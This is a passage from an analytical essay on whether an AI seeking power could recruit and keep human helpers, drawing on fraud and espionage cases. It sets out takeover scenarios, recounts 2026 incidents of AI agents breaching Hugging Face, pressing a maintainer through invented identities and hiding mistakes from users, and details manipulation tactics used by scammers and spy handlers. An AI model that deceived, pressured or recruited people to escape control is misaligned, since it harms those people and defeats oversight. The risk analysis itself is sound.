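Copies of an AI could replace most human office workers. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. An AI with that many copies would have little use for human programmers or accountants, though it would still need people to do physical work and sign contracts.

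An AI could use other AIs instead of people for computer work, but it could still have trouble keeping them willing to help. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* describes how, in mid-2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, while trying to complete tasks OpenAI had given them. Some agents ended their own runs to produce information for the rest, a sacrifice few human helpers would make. But a minority refused to take part and called the plan unethical.

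Robots could eventually do the physical work, but people would have to build and install the first ones. In the comments on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a reader asked what a highly persuasive AI would do with its power if civilization couldn't run without humans. The reply was that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the production of robots that could run things by themselves, and then take over.

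Under that plan, the AI needs human help only until enough robots are working. It would have some idea of when that will be, while its helpers might not, much like a player in a repeated game who secretly knows which round is the last. Even before then, it might not need much loyalty, because companies want robots for their own reasons and people who build them for wages are already doing what the AI needs.

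### Open bargaining

An AI could also avoid the need for deception by telling people what it wants and offering them a good deal. Karnofsky suggests that, besides making promises to individuals, AIs might strike a deal with a government to defend some piece of territory.

An AI sheltered by a government would still need its continued cooperation. The government would have to keep supplying land, electricity and protection, and it could ask for more once the AI had moved in. With no court to enforce the bargain, regular payments would keep the government cooperating more reliably than a promise of power after the takeover, because the government couldn't check whether the AI would keep that promise until it was too late.

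### What AI agents did in 2026

By early December 2026, no clear case was known of an AI recruiting a lasting human ally on its own initiative. The closest incident happened in July, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent working on a hacking challenge tried to insert harmful code into a public software project. It used invented online identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs of the challenge, and nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone.

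The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, and AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The agent was trying to get a single approval from the maintainer. It could not have bought that permission from a stranger, but it had no evident need for the maintainer's help afterward.

RentAHuman provides weaker evidence. One account offered $90 for the design of a robot body, in a listing written as if by the AI that would use the body. Mehta and Deshkumar think the timing of the account's posts fits an AI acting alone, but they can't rule out that a person is behind such accounts.

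Most incidents that companies and researchers disclosed in 2026 involved AI agents acting through computer systems. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* lists models that hid mistakes from users, left instructions for future versions of themselves and used websites to exchange information. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported further cases in October involving financial, medical and government data.

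This record suggests that agents with a computer task and computer access usually have little need to persuade anyone. It is weaker evidence about an AI that wanted power, because the agents were mostly doing tasks people had set them, which didn't require a building or a political ally. Recruitment may also be harder to detect than hacking. AISI discovered its incident because security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, whereas a polite email asking for a favor looks like ordinary business. OpenAI described its six cases as an initial set, not a full account.

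### How much continuity each role needs

Premise 2 is most convincing for people whose access or authority an AI can't buy from someone else. A technician who keeps unauthorized servers off a data center's inventory has to lie at every audit, and a replacement would need both the job and the willingness to lie. A patron in government is at least as hard to replace, because a successor may owe the AI nothing. The premise is much weaker for people who run errands. For political support, it applies to supporters as a group more than to any one of them.

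| Role | Example | Continuity needed from the same person | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off task | Delivering a package | None, apart from silence if the person has learned something | Another stranger |
| Long-term insider | A technician who hides servers from auditors | High, for as long as the servers stay hidden | Someone with the same access, or software if it takes over the inventory |
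| Political supporter | A voter who opposes shutting the AI down | Low for each person, though the movement has to last | New supporters |
| Powerful patron | A head of government who shelters the AI's data centers | High, until the AI can protect itself | A rival or successor, on new terms |

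## How frauds end, and which ones continue

An insider who hides servers from auditors is useful only while they keep doing it. Premise 1 combines two claims, that frauds extract once and that they then disengage. If both are right, fraudsters have never had to keep someone cooperating, and we can learn little from their methods about how an AI could. But either claim can be true without the other. A fraudster may take money from the same person many times before leaving, or take it once and then find another use for them.

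### The classic confidence game

The confidence game, or con, fits the premise best. *On Cooling the Mark Out* (Goffman, 1952) outlines its usual stages. First the roper, who finds victims for the team, gets to know a likely one, the "mark". Once the mark trusts the team, it lets him invest in a gambling venture that he thinks is rigged in his favor. The team lets him win a little, then persuades him to invest more. He loses all of it in a supposed accident or mistake, and the team leaves, which con artists call the blowoff or the sting.

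The con contains a short repeated game in which only the team knows which round is last. The early winnings are real, and the mark returns because the team has paid him so far.

Some marks complain to the police or chase the team. Goffman explains that this hurts business by damaging the team's reputation with potential marks and with police officers it hasn't yet bribed. So one operator sometimes stays behind to console the mark until he accepts the loss and goes home quietly, which con artists call cooling the mark out.

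In Goffman's view, the lost money only partly explains the mark's anger. He also joined the scheme to prove that he was shrewd, and he was fooled. The cooler helps him find a view of himself that he can accept. The mark is easier to keep quiet because going to the police would mean admitting that he thought he was profiting from a rigged bet.

Goffman contrasts con artists with businesses that can't leave their disappointed customers behind. A restaurant hostess calms these customers down, and large stores have complaint departments for the same purpose. Con artists can leave because they work anonymously and can find new marks elsewhere. An AI that depended on one secret building would be more like the restaurant, because a disappointed helper could tell the police where the building was.

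The essay is mainly about how people adapt to failure, and it doesn't count cons or follow marks afterward. It is good evidence that con artists had a routine for leaving, but it doesn't show how often they came back to a mark who still had money.

### Romance-baiting

A romance-baiting scam takes much longer. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, mainly about scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. The researchers also interviewed five victims.

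They divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers send huge numbers of messages, often pretending to have the wrong number, and ask those who answer about their job, family and investment experience. The workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep raising doubts.

The Line takes weeks or months. Workers pose as an attractive, wealthy person, write to the victim every day, and gradually mention their success as an investor. One trafficking survivor played a woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask for details about it.

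When the victim trusts this person, the worker must hand the conversation to senior staff, who carry out the Sinker. They introduce the victim to a fake cryptocurrency platform that shows large profits and often pays out a small withdrawal, then press for larger investments. When the victim tries to withdraw more, they use invented fees, frozen accounts and "system errors" as pretexts to demand further payments. The scammers stop replying once the victim runs out of money or gives up.

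In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on the Hook and the Line, and the other 13 percent handled the Sinker, management, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues argue, based partly on their week-long conversation experiment, that software could take over most of the 87 percent's work. The split may differ elsewhere, but the interviewees agreed that senior specialists take over for the Sinker.

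Most of the work therefore goes into building a relationship that a small group of specialists then uses up. Gressel and colleagues don't describe anyone doing the cooler's job. The scammers may not need one, since the authorities catch fewer than 0.05 percent of them, according to an estimate the researchers cite.

In romance-baiting, the scammer maintains a long relationship with the victim in order to extract money. The victim pays in installments and then pays fees to try to get the money back, so the extraction isn't one-time. Romance-baiting therefore contradicts the first half of premise 1 but supports the second.

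The compounds keep a second group of deceived people, their own workers, many of whom arrived through trafficking or false job offers. Managers overcharge them for amenities to put them in debt, and one insider reported a bill for breathing the sea air. Managers also threaten violence when workers miss quotas.

Fraudsters obtain this sustained cooperation from people they have deceived, but it depends largely on confinement. We can learn little from it about how an AI could keep a helper who is free to leave, unless the AI already had people willing to act as guards.

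### Ponzi schemes

Some frauds work only if victims stay. A Ponzi scheme pays existing investors with money from new ones. According to *Ponzi Scheme*, a page on the US government's website for investors, such schemes need a constant flow of new money and tend to collapse when many investors cash out. The operator therefore has to persuade people to leave their money in the scheme.

Bernard Madoff managed this for at least fifteen years. According to the charges in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Bernard L. Madoff* (2009), the scheme ran from at least the 1980s until his arrest on December 11, 2008. At the end of November 2008, the firm's statements showed a total of $64.8 billion in about 4,800 client accounts, but the firm held only a small fraction of that.

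Madoff pleaded guilty on March 12, 2009, and said his fraud had begun in the early 1990s. In the court transcript published by the Justice Department, he said he had deposited clients' money in a bank account instead of investing it, and had paid withdrawals from the same account. He said he had expected the scheme to end soon and had hoped to get himself and his clients out of it, but that this proved "ultimately impossible".

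A con artist plans from the start to take the money and leave, but Madoff had to keep his fraud going. To avoid exposure, he had to pay every client who asked for money, so a client who tested him by making a withdrawal would not have discovered the fraud.

The clients' long loyalty is less impressive than it seems, because they only had to leave their money alone, which took no effort and seemed to be making them rich. New deposits did require a decision, but the false profits on their statements made it easy. A recruited agent who copies files, by contrast, has to take a new risk each month.

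Madoff's employees are closer to the kind of helper an AI would need. Prosecutors said that Madoff hired numerous people for the back office, many with little or no relevant training or experience, and had them produce false account statements and trade confirmations. They had to do this work every month. Some of them may have understood little of what they were doing, and their salaries gave them an ordinary reason to keep working.

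In December 2024 the Justice Department announced the last payments from a fund for Madoff's victims. By then the fund had paid more than $4.3 billion to 40,930 people, covering almost 94 percent of their losses. Investors who never meant to help commit a crime had supplied the money that kept the scheme going.

### Going back to the same victim

A fraudster can also return to the same victim with new stories. Kessie (2026), in *45-Year-Old Pleads Guilty to $300,000 Fraud Case in US*, describes how Rithy Ham of Washington state invented two women and persuaded someone in Portland that they needed help. The victim paid for their living costs and for nursing school. In November 2022 the victim sent about $37,000, supposedly to help one of the women escape from traffickers, and a few months later withdrew almost $21,000 from a retirement account.

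The payments came to $333,249 between September 2020 and May 2024, or about $7,600 a month. To keep them coming, Ham needed two believable characters and repeated emergencies. He also wrote to the victim under his own name, so the victim had someone real to deal with throughout.

In a recovery scam, a fraudster contacts someone who has already lost money to fraud and offers to get it back for a fee. This fraudster may have no connection to the first and may only have a list of victims. Recovery scams show that one person can be deceived repeatedly, but not that one deceiver can keep a relationship going.

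Some victims pay even though they doubt the story. Fortune (2026) describes a woman called Jean who knew in the back of her mind that "Donnie" didn't exist. Everyone in her life had been warning her for months, but she knew she would send the money anyway. Her case suggests that a deceiver doesn't have to keep the lie perfect if the victim wants the relationship enough.

All these victims have a limited amount to give. When the savings and the credit run out, a fraudster who only wants payments has no reason to stay.

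### Money mules

When a victim has no money left, fraudsters can still use the victim's bank account to receive what they steal from other people. A person who moves stolen money for them, knowingly or not, is called a money mule. According to the US Justice Department's COPS Office, which supports local police, fraudsters abroad need money mules because their victims usually think they are dealing with someone who lives or used to live in the United States, and might hesitate to send money to a foreign account.

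Some fraudsters want a victim mainly to handle payments for them. In the Hindustan Times' *Romance Scammers Turned a Texas Man Into an Unwitting Money Mule*, a sheriff's investigator says that scammers want "a U.S. citizen with a pulse" and that money they can steal from that person is a bonus. The investigator worked on the case of Garrick Stafford, who texted with "Sarah" for nearly two years. He gave her $15,000 of his savings, ran up another $15,000 in credit-card debt, and collected payments for her at her request. About $21,000 that a scammer had taken from a company ended up in his account.

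*Money Mules*, from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), divides mules by what they know. Unwitting mules don't realize they are part of a crime, and generally believe they are helping a partner or an employer. Witting mules ignore warning signs or are willfully blind, and may keep opening accounts after bank staff warn them. Complicit mules know their role, and some advertise their services or recruit others.

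Unwitting mules correspond to unwitting helpers, and complicit mules are close to knowing allies. Witting mules are harder to place because they could find out what they are doing but choose not to. An AI's helpers might also include people like this, such as a technician who suspects that something is wrong with a client and is careful not to ask.

IC3 says that witting money mules generally begin as unwitting ones. The deception that recruits them therefore doesn't have to last for them to keep working.

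### Messages between scammers and mules

*Laundering Love* (Huhn, 2023), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, is the closest study of how this happens. Huhn analyzed more than 134,000 text messages between three offenders and 22 victims of romance scams, and interviewed three other victims in person. Three of the 22 had intentionally helped an offender launder money, and their conversations made up 87 percent of the messages.

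That is roughly 39,000 messages for each knowing mule and about 900 for each of the other victims. Turning a victim into a mule may take that much attention, but a conversation also grows longer when the victim doesn't leave, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the attention produced the loyalty.

The main finding of *Laundering Love* is that the offenders repeated certain claims from the beginning, such as that they loved the victim or had a large inheritance, and later used them to justify requests. They were still repeating these claims when the victim was laundering money. In one exchange from August 2020, an offender passed off money stolen from a US government payroll program as a debt that a manager owed him. He told the victim again that he loved her, that nothing bad would happen and that the money was legitimate.

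People become more likely to believe a statement the more often they hear it, which psychologists call the repetition-induced truth effect. Huhn argues that scammers exploit this effect. Earlier researchers used "grooming" for the time a scammer spends preparing a victim to part with money, but Huhn uses it for the strategic repetition itself, which continues after the victim pays and into the laundering.

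If that is right, the same method gets the first payment and keeps the mule working afterward. This counts against premise 3, that the two require different methods.

Huhn also found that a person can be a scam victim and a knowing offender at the same time. A mule may know that transferring the money is a crime and still deny that the relationship is a scam. A handler or an AI could benefit from the same combination, because the helper only has to be wrong about the belief that makes the work seem worthwhile.

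Huhn draws on research by Clinton Free and Pamela Murphy on people who commit fraud together to explain why someone would choose to commit the crime. Free and Murphy found that emotional bonds can lead people who aren't generally inclined to crime into fraud. A lonely person may prefer breaking the law to losing the relationship, so loneliness makes it harder to leave.

Other cases fit this finding. In CBS News' *Orange County mother warns others of romance "catfishing" scams*, a woman called Jaimi checked a suitor's photographs, found that they showed a model with a different name, and confronted him. She let him use her bank account anyway, supposedly to pay his employees overseas. Another woman who thought the same man was her boyfriend lost at least $100,000.

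The study has serious limits as a guide to keeping helpers. Three knowing mules are too few to show what is typical, and the offenders whose messages reach a researcher may be unusual. None of the three people Huhn interviewed had been a mule, so the account of why mules go along comes from the messages and from research on other people. Huhn built the explanation from the data, a method called grounded theory, so testing it would require a different set of messages. An offender who repeats himself may be keeping a mule loyal, or the mule might have stayed anyway.

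Three of the 22 victims in this sample became knowing mules. This is not a retention rate, because it doesn't measure how many mules were still working after six months.

### From romance to fear

Laura Kowal, a widowed healthcare executive from Illinois, met a man who called himself Frank Borg on a dating site. According to CBS News' *When her mother went missing*, the relationship began in October 2018 with florid emails and giddy phone calls. Frank persuaded her to invest with his trading firm. CBS News' *In one woman's mysterious drowning, signs of a national romance scam epidemic* puts her losses at $1.5 million, while a later report, *Romance scam "money mules" sentenced*, puts them at nearly $2 million.

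CBS News' *Romance scammers turn victims into "money mules"* reports that by the second year, Frank was telling her how to set up fake companies and bank accounts to move money. She also created fake dating profiles for him. In a letter to her daughter, she wrote that she had been living a double life and had tried many times to stop, but knew she would end up dead.

In August 2020, a couple out fishing found her body in the Mississippi River. The autopsy report lists drowning as the cause of death. Several detectives seem to believe that she killed herself, but they haven't made a formal finding. Her daughter holds the scammers responsible.

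Kowal first helped the criminals because she wanted the relationship, but by the end she seems to have kept helping because she was afraid to leave it. Moving stolen money had also made her an offender, which gave the criminals a threat they didn't have at the start. James Barnacle, who headed the FBI's financial crimes section, told CBS News that scammers use this as a hook.

One of Kowal's early payments, $75,000, went to three people near Chicago. Jennifer Gosha, one of the three, was dating another, who she believed was a doctor. She said he first asked for ordinary favors, such as picking up his dry cleaning, and that his requests grew more involved over time. She maintained that she had not knowingly taken part in the fraud. A judge sentenced her to three years' probation and her boyfriend to 20 years in prison.

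### Why mules stay and why they stop

Most mules may not last nearly as long as Kowal. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a British government study, surveyed 99 people who had moved money for others. Respondents reported 251 separate activities, 36 percent of which had happened only once. None of the nine former mules interviewed for the study had been involved for as long as a month.

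Some recruiters stopped calling. One mule passed on £2,000, received £500 and never heard about moving money again. But police officers interviewed for the study thought that recruiters use a mule until the authorities step in. The researchers didn't interview recruiters, so they couldn't explain why some stopped earlier. A recruiter who can easily find another account may see no reason to keep using one that a bank might be watching.

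The study probably misses the mules who stay longest. The survey was open only to people who said they would be willing to move money in a hypothetical situation, so it doesn't represent mules in general. For the interviews, the researchers excluded anyone still moving money or facing prosecution for it, and all nine interviewees had been unwitting mules.

Recruiters had to put some effort into maintaining even these short relationships. When mules had doubts, recruiters first tried to reassure them. One sent pictures of a passport, and another added the mule to a WhatsApp group of supposed colleagues who said they had been doing the work for years. If reassurance failed, recruiters turned to guilt and then to threats. One mule who tried to leave received a picture of their own passport and address.

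Lori Ann Kimball, a widow from Colorado, is a clearer example of sustained cooperation. In CBS News' *Colorado woman ignored warnings, joined romance scam operation*, prosecutors say she met "Joe Hart" on a dating app in early 2022 and later sent him a large amount of her own money. A month after that, he began sending her money from other victims. Over almost two years she passed on $3.49 million from at least 15 people.

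She did more than follow instructions. She used at least 20 bank accounts and seven cryptocurrency accounts, and opened new ones when banks and exchanges asked questions. She told one bank that the victims were investors in an insurance business. She kept going after a friend told her that Hart wasn't real, after a police officer warned her twice, and after one victim wrote to her. In her plea agreement, she admitted deliberately ignoring the warnings. She kept only a small amount of the money, so payment doesn't explain why she continued.

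Warnings seem to work much better on most other mules. The COPS Office says the vast majority of people who get a warning letter stop moving money. But Natalie Reda, a retired postal inspector who also warned mules first, told CBS News that they often kept moving money. Neither gives a count. Reda was talking about romance scam victims, who may be more attached to their scammers than the average mule is.

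If the COPS Office is right, most mules keep working because of a false belief that an official letter can correct. Jeffreson and colleagues found that friends and relatives could also correct it by confirming a mule's suspicions. Some mules also lost trust when they didn't get the payment they expected. The attachment that kept Kimball working despite repeated warnings appears to be less common, and the evidence doesn't show whether scammers can produce it at will or only find it in some of the people they approach.

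Mules' work is also unusually easy to check. The Justice Department reports that a Missouri woman named Waller received more than 70 packages in 60 days, some containing cash from victims, and forwarded part of the money. People using internet addresses in Nigeria tracked one shipment of $35,000 to her home 164 times in less than 24 hours. The scammers could therefore tell almost at once whether the cash had arrived, whereas a handler can rarely check a secret report so quickly.

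### How much of premise 1 survives

Frauds extract once in the classic con and with some mules, but not as a general rule. Romance-baiting scammers charge one fee after another, Ham collected payments for almost four years, and a Ponzi scheme can't survive without investors who stay. These cases don't show what share of victims or stolen money each kind of fraud accounts for, so the relative scale of one-time and continuing fraud is unknown.

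The claim that fraudsters disengage holds up better when limited to victims who have only money to give, since those relationships end when the money runs out. A fraudster who needs someone's bank account has the same reason as a spy handler to keep that person, because the account can be used repeatedly. Some fraudsters have kept a money mule for about two years.

A more accurate premise would be that fraudsters leave when a person has nothing more to offer or is easy to replace. That weakens the objection to using scams as a model. An AI that needed someone to move money, receive packages or hold accounts in their own name could learn from fraud how to recruit that person and keep them for some time, even after they became suspicious.

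These cases are less informative about a technician who has to deceive auditors for ten years. Madoff's scheme lasted longer than that, but his clients mostly just had to leave their money alone. In the cases described here, the mules who took active risks for a deceiver worked for two years at most, and a bank, the police or a prosecutor usually exposed them. Mules who lose interest and quietly stop, or who are still working, don't produce a court file.

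## How intelligence services keep recruited agents working

Few fraud cases resemble that of a technician who deceives auditors for ten years, but some espionage cases do. According to Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years without pay. According to Premise 4, long relationships like this make espionage a better model than fraud for an AI that needs lasting help. Whether this is true depends on how often recruited agents keep working for years and why they do.

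### The recruitment cycle

Burkett, writing in the CIA's journal in 2013, divides an officer's work into six steps. The officer first spots someone who could supply information the government wants, then assesses that person's access, motives and weaknesses. Next, the officer develops the relationship, testing the person with small requests, and then recruits them by asking them to spy. During handling, the officer trains the agent, assigns tasks and holds meetings. Finally, the officer passes the agent to a colleague or ends the contact.

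Many spies volunteer and so skip the early steps of the recruitment cycle, but they still need handling, and the term "recruited agent" includes them. Services that hire saboteurs through Telegram for single jobs skip most of the cycle.

Until a person agrees to spy, the intelligence officer is seeking a single decision and can still back out. The Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, taught its officers to hint at a proposal and leave themselves a way out in case the person refused. Once the person agrees, the handler wants a continuing supply of documents, so the agent has to keep the job that gives access to them. Wilder (2017), in *Why Spy Now?*, describes the handler's aim as keeping the spy undetected and the information flowing.

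A handler therefore has a reason to protect the agent, unlike the specialists who take a romance-baiting victim's savings. But the handler typically has diplomatic immunity, and only the agent is truly at risk, according to NOIR4USA's *Factors Driving for Reconciliation*.

### Motives for starting and for staying

Intelligence officers traditionally explain spying with the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, compromise and ego. Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, trace it to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. They consider it conventional wisdom unsupported by research. MICE was meant to explain why people start spying, which may not be why they continue.

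Regular pay gives an agent something to lose by stopping, but the arrangement can collapse if the payments end. John Walker, a US Navy radioman, sold secrets to the Soviet Union for years. In an interview quoted in *The Psychology of Espionage* (Wilder, 2017), he said that the Soviets had cut off his money and that he could no longer pay his former wife to keep quiet, and that she then called the FBI.

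Ideology can keep an agent working without pay, as it did with Montes. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer, spied unpaid for the Soviet Union from 1933 until he defected. But such an agent is loyal to a cause and may stop believing in it.

Compromise means blackmail or some other threat. Burkett says it often produces angry, resentful agents who do just enough to avoid punishment. The game theory of exit costs predicts the same result. Burkett also says CIA training actively discourages the use of compromise.

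Ego includes the wish for recognition and for revenge on an employer. Burkett thinks such feelings can lead someone to start spying but doubts that they are enough to sustain it for decades.

Burkett's alternative is RASCLS, which stands for reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. The psychologist Robert Cialdini described these six principles in a 1984 book on how salespeople, fundraisers and con artists get people to comply. The table gives Burkett's examples of how they apply to spying.

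| Principle | Getting agreement | Keeping the agent working |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | The officer helps with a visa or a minor problem, so the person feels obliged | The handler helps the agent look good in their official job |
| Authority | The officer suggests that a powerful government stands behind the offer | The agent relies on the handler's skill in secret work |
| Scarcity | The officer presents the offer as a fleeting chance to act on one's beliefs | Little use, except to warn that superiors want results |
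| Commitment and consistency | The person hands over something minor, such as an internal telephone directory | Past cooperation makes the next request seem consistent |
| Liking | The officer finds shared interests and offers praise | The agent looks forward to meeting someone who understands them |
| Social proof | The officer mentions others who made the same choice | The handler describes how other agents carried out similar tasks |

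All of Burkett's influence principles except scarcity have an obvious use after recruitment. If they work as Burkett believes, premise 3 is too strong, because much of what gets a person to agree also keeps them cooperating.

The clearest examples involve commitment. Clyde Conrad, an American sergeant who sold NATO war plans to Hungary, recruited other soldiers gradually. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) describes how Conrad first asked Roderick Ramsay to photograph people he was meeting and to carry money across borders. Ramsay later stole classified documents, then used the same technique to recruit others without telling Conrad.

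During the Korean War, Chinese interrogators asked American prisoners to admit that life in the United States was imperfect, then had them write down, expand and defend the admission. Burkett reports that many who later confessed to war crimes came to believe their confessions, at least for a time. But these men were captives, and the method did not work on every prisoner.

The evidence that RASCLS keeps agents working is thin. Cialdini's experiments tested whether ordinary people would agree to a request, and sometimes to a second one, but not whether they would keep doing secret work for years. Burkett applies the principles to famous spies after the fact, and six principles this broad could explain almost any successful case. A better test would compare agents whose handlers used the principles with agents whose handlers didn't, and count how many in each group were still working some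 years later.

### What handlers do

A recruited agent effectively has two jobs. They must do the official job well enough to keep their access, while also collecting secrets, travelling safely to meetings and looking for new ways to meet the handler's needs. Burkett says many agents burn out, break down or decide they can't go on. Others make so many mistakes that the handler suspends the relationship to keep both of them safe.

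Handlers must also judge whether an agent who still turns up is cooperating properly. Burkett suggests asking whether the agent admits when they don't know something, names their sources, and hands over material that would get them into trouble if discovered. An agent who limits which subjects they report on may be holding back. Handlers can't check most reports directly, and these signs partly make up for that.

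Handlers can also use pay to control an agent, but this has drawbacks. Christopher Felix, a former operations officer whom Burkett quotes, often saw American handlers cut off an agent's money to enforce discipline. Felix thought this turned the agent into a kind of pensioner, whose information was often highly unreliable. Burkett adds that an agent who believes in the work may resent being treated as hired help.

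A service can also keep an agent working while cheating him. From October 1943 to March 1944, Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in Turkey, photographed secret documents and sold them to Germany for £15,000 a roll of film. Camp reports that the Germans paid him in counterfeit notes, but he kept delivering because he thought they were keeping the bargain.

Other rewards come later or go to someone else. Hungarian intelligence promised Zoltan Szabo, the soldier who recruited Conrad, better treatment for his parents in Hungary as well as money. A promise of a later reward is easier to believe when it comes from a government that will still exist in ten years. The CIA and British intelligence promised to take care of the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky if he settled in the West. The Soviets caught him first, but Burkett says the CIA provided for his family, partly through the proceeds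 of a book.

Much of the rest of a handler's work is reassuring the agent. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running*, the former CIA officer Marc Polymeropoulos writes that agents often treat their handlers like priests, confessing to them and asking their advice on matters unrelated to spying. One officer prayed with an agent whose country did not allow religion. Another agent, about to leave on a dangerous assignment, told his handler that he would think of him every day, because the lives of the agent's family and tribe depended on the handler.

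Handlers have to provide this support with very little contact, since someone could see them together at any meeting. Brookings' *Inside the Mind of the Spy* describes an officer in a war zone who could meet an agent for only 15 minutes at a time. Extremists had murdered the agent's son, and the officer called headquarters to ask how to show sympathy in so short a time. The agent kept spying despite the brief meetings, which suggests that his own reasons mattered more than the attention he got.

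### When a new officer takes over

Officers move on to other posts, so an agent who works for many years usually has several handlers. Polymeropoulos writes in Engelsberg Ideas that agents quite often have second thoughts when the officer who recruited them leaves. One told him, "really I am spying for you, not the US government". A closer relationship with the first officer may be harder to transfer to the next.

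Burkett advises the departing officer to hand over authority smoothly to the replacement. Neither Burkett nor Polymeropoulos says how many agents quit when their officer is replaced. If many did, personal attachment must have been a major reason for their service, whereas if most carried on as before, the money, the cause or the danger of leaving would probably explain it. Polymeropoulos's experience suggests that attachment matters for some agents, but his account doesn't show how many.

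### A single sale that became nine years

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, went through the cycle in an unusual order because he volunteered before the KGB had spotted or developed him. In 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information for $50,000, which he said he needed to avoid bankruptcy. Burkett says Ames meant it to be a single exchange, so Ames himself was planning one-time extraction.

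Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the Soviet embassy in Washington, paid CIA officer Aldrich Ames and set about making him a regular source. By his account, Cherkashin made no threats. He told Ames that the KGB cared only about his security and would follow any rules he set. He then said the KGB couldn't protect Ames without knowing who might tell the CIA about him. Ames wrote down the names of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union and asked only that these people learn nothing about him.

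If this account is accurate, Cherkashin used Ames's fear of exposure to get more from him. But it comes from Cherkashin's own memoir and describes one of his greatest successes. Wilder says Ames made a calculated decision to name the people who could expose him, and quotes a *New York Times* account in which Ames first sold two names and volunteered the longer list a month later. In that version, Ames may not have needed much persuading.

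During the handling stage, the KGB nearly exposed Ames, its own source. It rounded up the people he had named so quickly that the CIA had reason to suspect a traitor, and all but one were executed. Ames later said he was shocked and scared, and that he would have passed on the names one at a time if he had known. The KGB told him it regretted having to act that way. From at least 1986, it also ran a disinformation campaign to persuade the CIA that the losses had some other cause.

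The KGB risked losing Ames for a large gain, then used its resources as a state to limit the damage, which few deceivers could do.

Money helped keep Ames working, but spending it helped expose him. He received an estimated $2.7 million, bought a house for more than $500,000 in cash, and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work on a salary of less than $70,000. He was arrested in 1994 and sentenced to life in prison.

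Ames's case makes the distinction between one-time extraction and sustained cooperation less sharp. His first sale of secrets was a serious crime that the KGB knew about, so Cherkashin did not need to mention blackmail. Continuing also brought Ames more money and some protection.

### Charney's stages of a spy's life

The psychiatrist David Charney thinks most spies come to feel trapped. He worked for the defense of three Americans accused of spying: the FBI agents Earl Pitts and Robert Hanssen, and Brian Regan of the Air Force. According to Reeves (2014), Charney spent two hours a week with them for a year. He drew on their accounts, and on other cases and studies, to describe ten stages in the life of an "insider spy", someone who already holds a position of trust when they begin spying.

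Irvin (2016), in *NOIR*, sets out the stages of a spy's life. Early experiences may make a person more vulnerable, then personor professional setbacks pile up until spying seems like a solution. Charney believes the central cause is an intolerable sense of personal failure, which may be invisible to everyone else. The last stages cover the time before arrest, the arrest and the years in prison. The middle stages are the most relevant to keeping a helper.

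NOIR4USA's *Life Stages of Insider Spy* describes a period of relief after recruitment, a "honeymoon" of one to several months in which money worries ease and the new handler seems respectful and appreciative. Then the crisis that led the person to spy passes, and remorse sets in. The spy can't confess without going to prison, and suspects that the handler won't let them leave. Irvin says that if spies express doubts, their new friends may threaten them or their families.

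A spy's active service can last from days to decades and is mostly drudgery. The original motive may disappear once the debts are paid or the hated boss leaves. The spy also learns that spies are usually exposed by a defector from the other side, so even perfect technique offers little protection.

Some spies then try to go dormant by making excuses, procrastinating and delivering less, hoping the handler will lose interest. Spies may also go dormant because the handler orders a pause for security or because they move to a job without useful access. These pauses usually end when the handler demands more work or tells the spy to find a better position.

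Charney's spies keep working later on in large part because of what they would face if they quit. Those who go dormant show that a trapped helper can withhold effort without openly refusing.

Three prisoners are a weak basis for a general theory, even with supporting material from other cases. NOIR4USA's *The Ten Life Stages of the Insider Spy* quotes Jeffrey Carney, an American who spied for East Germany, as saying that the stages accurately describe what a spy goes through. But the page exists to promote Charney's ideas, so it is unlikely to include quotes from spies who disagreed.

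The remorse stage is the most doubtful. Charney and Irvin report that spies in Project Slammer showed no remorse until after their arrest. The US government study initially interviewed 30 imprisoned spies. They might have hidden their regret earlier, or only begun to feel it in prison. Charney had also told Pitts that talking openly was a way to partly redeem himself, which gave Pitts a reason to describe his past in terms of regret. Ames, interviewed after his arrest, said he didn't believe he had affected the country's security.

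There is better evidence that spies feel trapped. Slammer also found that excitement faded, stress grew, and spies were reluctant to get out because they feared punishment, all of which can happen without remorse.

### A safe way out

Charney's remedy is a National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation, modeled on the US witness protection program, where spies could turn themselves in before anyone caught them. It would be independent of the intelligence agencies, because a spy who resents an employer is unlikely to trust it. Irvin explains that the spy would accept penalties, give up any gains and sign a lifelong agreement to cooperate. In return, the spy would avoid a long prison term and public disgrace.

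The proposal works by reducing what a helper loses by leaving. In the earlier example, the helper would lose 10 by staying and 12 by leaving, so reducing the loss from leaving to 8 would be enough to make the helper go.

Irvin argues that the office would also affect spies who never used it. Handlers would wonder whether an agent had already switched sides, and so would become less warm and trusting. That could weaken the attachment that keeps some agents working, although a handler might respond by offering more money.

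No such office existed when Irvin wrote, so its claimed benefits are supporters' predictions. An easier way out might also make people less afraid to start spying, which is why Irvin insists that nobody would escape punishment. The idea could also be useful outside espionage, since an employee who had secretly helped an AI and was afraid to admit it would face a similar choice.

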